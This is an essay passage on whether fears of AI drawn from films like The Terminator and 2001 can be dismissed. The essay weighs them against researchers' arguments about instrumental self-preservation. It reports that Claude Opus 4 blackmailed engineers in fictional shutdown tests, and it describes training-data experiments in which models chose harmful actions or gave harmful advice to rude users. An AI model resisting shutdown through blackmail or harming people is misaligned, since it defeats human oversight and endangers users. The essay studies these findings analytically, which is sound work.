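Yudkowsky also objects to starting with a film and asking whether it is right. Someone who asks whether AI will keep people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has picked one future out of an enormous number without a reason. He counts evidence in *bits*, each of which halves the number of possibilities. If it takes 100 bits to pick out a claim, the first 98 still leave four candidates. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed before anyone has a reason to discuss that particular future, and a person who starts from a film has skipped gathering it.

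### What scientists passed on to storytellers

The off-track premise would be doubtful if writers got their ideas from people who understood the technology, and sometimes they did. Jordan, Mubin and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science-Fiction in HCI Literature*, note that science fiction creators regularly consult researchers, and mention that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, contributed to *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

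The mathematician I. J. Good, who also advised on *2001*, had raised the problem of controlling intelligent machines in print three years before audiences saw HAL. In a 1965 paper, he argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still cleverer ones. Such a machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, he wrote, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

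Advising on the film doesn't show that Good predicted HAL's murders, because an adviser can explain what a spaceship's computer might be able to do while the director decides the plot. Good also wrote in the paper that people seldom made his point about control outside science fiction, and that science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously. If he got part of his worry from stories, his work on the film is weaker evidence that the stories were right.

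Vernor Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote novels about superhuman intelligence. In a 1993 essay, he predicted that people would have the means to create it within 30 years. But his expertise doesn't make his plots predictions. Yudkowsky recalls someone arguing that connecting brains to computers would not make people much cleverer, because a character in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* had very advanced technology and wasn't all that powerful. Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending the abilities of a fictional character. Vinge's decision to limit the character's power was at most weak evidence of what Vinge expected, and he may have made it only for the sake of the story.

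The invented figures used earlier show roughly how much weaker an expert's opinion becomes as evidence when it reaches us through a film. If an expert has a 70% chance of being worried in the dangerous worlds and 30% in the safe ones, one expert's worry raises the chance of danger from 10% to 21%. Now suppose a film-maker follows the expert's opinion one time in five and otherwise thinks only of drama, which leads to a hostile AI 80% of the time. Hostile AIs then appear in films in 78% of the dangerous worlds and 70% of the safe ones, so seeing one raises the chance of danger only from 10% to 11%.

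Strictly speaking, the off-track premise is false in this example, because what appears on screen depends slightly on the danger. But the premise is close enough to true that a debunker could fairly ignore the difference. Asking the expert is a better way to learn the expert's opinion than inferring it from what appears on screen.

Fiction can pass on scientific ideas. H. G. Wells drew on the chemist Frederick Soddy's work on radioactivity for *The World Set Free*, a 1914 novel in which atomic bombs destroy cities. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932. He conceived of a nuclear chain reaction the following year, and later said the novel had helped him see what it would mean. Wells got the details wrong, since his bombs went on exploding for days, but he was right that the energy in atoms could be used as a terrible weapon.

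Szilard could work out the physics himself, so he didn't have to trust Wells, whose novels also described a Martian invasion. Similarly, someone who watches HAL fight to stay switched on can ask whether a real machine would have any reason to do that. The answer depends on how machines work, not on whether the film is reliable.

### *The Terminator* and the researchers' argument

People who warn about AI often say their concern is nothing like *The Terminator*. In 2022 an Effective Altruism Forum user called skluug, who claims no expertise, argued that the two are very alike and that advocates should stop denying it. Whether this is right depends on which part of the film one compares with the researchers' argument.

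A common complaint is that film machines hate people, while researchers fear indifferent machines that would remove people as obstacles. But as skluug points out, Skynet shows no hatred. In *Terminator 2* it attacks because its operators try to shut it down, and in *2001* HAL turns on the crew after learning that they may disconnect it. The complaint fits *The Matrix* better, since one of its programs finds humanity disgusting.

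The film is less like the researchers' argument when it comes to consciousness. Skynet is dangerous almost as soon as it becomes self-aware, but the researchers' argument doesn't require a machine to be aware of anything. A chess program plays to win without, as far as anyone knows, wanting to, and a more capable system could pursue a harmful goal in the same way. Proof that machines can't be conscious would therefore undermine the film's story but not the researchers' argument. A real system's abilities might also grow over several years rather than suddenly, although some researchers expect a sudden leap.

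Skynet is software, although audiences remember the metal skeletons. Reason's *The Terminator*, a review of the film, notes that Skynet attacks first with the world's nuclear weapons and only later with robots. Researchers also worry mostly about software, which might copy itself, break into other computers or persuade people to help it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were also software.

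The researchers' argument doesn't involve the film's time travel, or a human resistance with a fair chance of winning. According to skluug, people would have no such chance against a machine far cleverer than they are, so the real danger could be worse than the one in the film. Both the film and the argument start with a powerful machine whose goals differ from ours, so it is reasonable to mention Skynet when explaining the argument. But the resemblance is not evidence that anyone will build such a machine.

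In his sequel, Arthur C. Clarke explains HAL's murders as the result of contradictory orders. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) compares these orders to the training of current AI models, which developers reward both for doing what users ask and for being suspicious of users' motives. This is only an analogy, since Clarke could not have known how such models would work.

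### Would a machine want to survive?

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun give a reason to think *The Terminator* is wrong. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge in pursuit of a goal, and argue that it doesn't supply the goal. In their view, machines lack an animal's survival instinct because they did not evolve by natural selection, and will pursue whatever goals people give them.

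Zador and LeCun also offer a debunking explanation, but they trace the fear more to our ancestry than to films. Among our primate ancestors, clever individuals tended to dominate others, so we assume that intelligence and the desire for power go together. They suggest we might not assume this if we had descended from elephants or orangutans. Female Asian elephants cooperate in close groups without a clear hierarchy, and orangutans live mostly alone.

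The standard reply is that a machine can have a reason to avoid shutdown without any such instinct. A robot told to fetch coffee cannot fetch it if somebody switches it off. Staying on would help with nearly any task, as would money, computing power and freedom from interference. According to this reply, trouble could start precisely because intelligence serves the goals we set, as Zador and LeCun say it does.

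A defender of the debunking explanation can answer that the coffee robot's reason to avoid shutdown is weak and disappears when the coffee arrives. Designers could also give machines modest goals and reward them for accepting shutdown. The disagreement is then about whether designers can do this reliably in systems that work for long periods on open-ended tasks, which people can test.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed engineers up to 96% of the time in fictional test scenarios where it faced being shut down. So a system that never went through natural selection can still act to preserve itself. But no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the same test, which suggests that developers can train the behaviour away, at least in situations they know about. Anthropic accepts that its checks cannot yet rule out catastrophic actions by its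 models.

Fiction may have helped cause the blackmail. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's technical account, think the model treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI to act. They say it "most likely learned" this expectation from science fiction. That was an inference. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran a more direct test by training small language models from scratch on different collections of text. When offered an acceptable action and a harmful one, the model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful one 45% of the time. The figure fell to 31% when the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, and to 9% when they instead added texts about well-behaved AIs. The filter removed news and research as well as stories, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference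 was due to fiction.

There is weaker evidence that stories about hostile robots in particular do harm. Adding texts about badly behaved AIs raised the figure only from 45% to 51%, and after the usual further training that model behaved better than the ordinary one. Stories without any AI in them can also affect a model. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people. In 100 of them, a helpful character gives harmful advice after being insulted. The model then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. Crime novels may therefore affect models as much as *The Terminator* does. But if stories do shape how AI behaves, it would be odd to be reassured that a danger "comes from science fiction".

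### Stories that make people hopeful

People who build AI have often taken ideas from fiction too. Amazon has said that the talking computer in *Star Trek* inspired its voice assistant, Alexa. Elon Musk's company xAI said in 2023 that it had modelled its new chatbot, Grok, on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. On the day in May 2024 when OpenAI announced a more lifelike voice for ChatGPT, Sam Altman posted the word "her", the title of a film in which a man falls in love with his computer's operating system. Dario Amodei's hopeful essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) refers to a novel by Iain M. Banks, who imagined a rich and free society looked after by benevolent machines.

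Liking frightening stories about AI doesn't always make someone afraid of it, either. Altman had already chosen to build AI when, in 2023, he complained that every early article about OpenAI used the same *Terminator* photograph. *Reason* also quotes him admitting that the greatest science fiction he knew was about AIs "going rogue".

Researchers seldom acknowledge such influences in their papers. Jordan and colleagues searched 5,812 papers from a leading conference on how people interact with computers and found 52, under 1%, that mentioned science fiction in a way relevant to the research. Some ideas also pass from researchers to fiction and back. John Underkoffler advised on the film *Minority Report*, in which Tom Cruise controls a computer by waving his hands, and later built a real system that worked the same way.

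If coming from fiction discredits fear of AI, it also discredits hope. Writers need loyal sidekicks as much as villains, and would have invented *Iron Man*'s Jarvis whether or not anyone could trust a real AI assistant. Friendly machines are common in films, so anyone who thinks Skynet has misled the public should suspect that Jarvis has too. A person who discounts only the frightening stories will end up more optimistic than the evidence justifies.

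Zador and LeCun are slightly inconsistent about fiction. They reject HAL and Skynet as guides to real AI, but cite Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human being, as a recognition that intelligence can serve whatever goals we choose. The First Law also comes from fiction, and Asimov based many of his plots on ways his laws could go wrong. However, Zador and LeCun's argument about natural selection is just as strong without Asimov.

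Taking inspiration from a story is different from believing it, though. An engineer who wants to build the *Star Trek* computer has a goal, which can't be debunked because it isn't a claim about the world. She needs evidence only when she predicts that her computer will be safe or will cure diseases. Likewise, someone can take the idea for a safety test from a film without believing the film.

Frightening stories can also make people want to build AI faster. Reynolds quotes Robert Work, then the American deputy defence secretary, who asked how the United States would respond "if our competitors go to Terminators" that could make decisions faster than people. Reynolds warns that such talk can encourage an arms race, since no country wants to lack a weapon its rivals have. He also quotes David Benson, who taught strategy to air force officers, as saying that both negative and positive portrayals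 of AI can "create unreasonably lofty expectations".

### When a real danger sounds like a film

People may also dismiss a real danger because it reminds them of a film, as Vicsek and Pinter feared. That would be a mistake even if films provided no evidence about AI. In the 1968 film *2001*, the computer HAL holds a conversation and beats an astronaut at chess, and no real computer at the time could have done both. Computers now can, and nobody takes the film as a reason to doubt it.

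According to skluug, advocates know that many people find *The Terminator* silly, so they deny the likeness and insist that they are worried about something else. He thinks this backfires because much of what seems silly is the idea of a machine wiping out humanity, which the audience is about to hear anyway. He would rather advocates admitted that the idea sounds strange and then defended it. As an encouraging precedent, he cites the philosopher Toby Ord's view that two popular films about asteroids helped win political support for tracking real ones.

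Yudkowsky would leave the films out of the discussion. He thinks that if it begins by refuting *The Terminator*, a screenwriter has already chosen the topic, and people will argue over who would win a war with robots instead of asking what kinds of AI someone might build. Both writers are guessing about how audiences react.

Some officials have met this kind of disbelief. According to Reynolds, John Shanahan, an American general who spoke to Congress about military AI, complained that "nobody believes it yet" because people had not seen it work. He wanted them to accept that it was "real and not just science fiction". But he was describing what AI could do for the armed forces, and people may doubt claims about a technology's benefits more readily than warnings about its dangers.

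The experiments on pictures and wording are indirect evidence on this question, and they don't suggest that most people dismiss a warning because it resembles a film. In Bingaman and colleagues' experiment, pictures of film villains seemed to make an alarming sentence about AI more effective. If the pictures had made the warning seem ridiculous, they should have weakened it. In Young and Carpenter's survey, the phrase "killer robots" had no detectable effect either way.

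Neither experiment measured whether people believed the danger was real. An average could also hide opposite reactions, with the film making some people more afraid and others more scornful. Researchers could give everyone the same accurate account of an AI incident, such as the attack on Hugging Face, and add a comparison with Skynet for a randomly chosen half. They would then need to ask participants how serious the incident was and how likely something worse is, as well as how they feel about AI.
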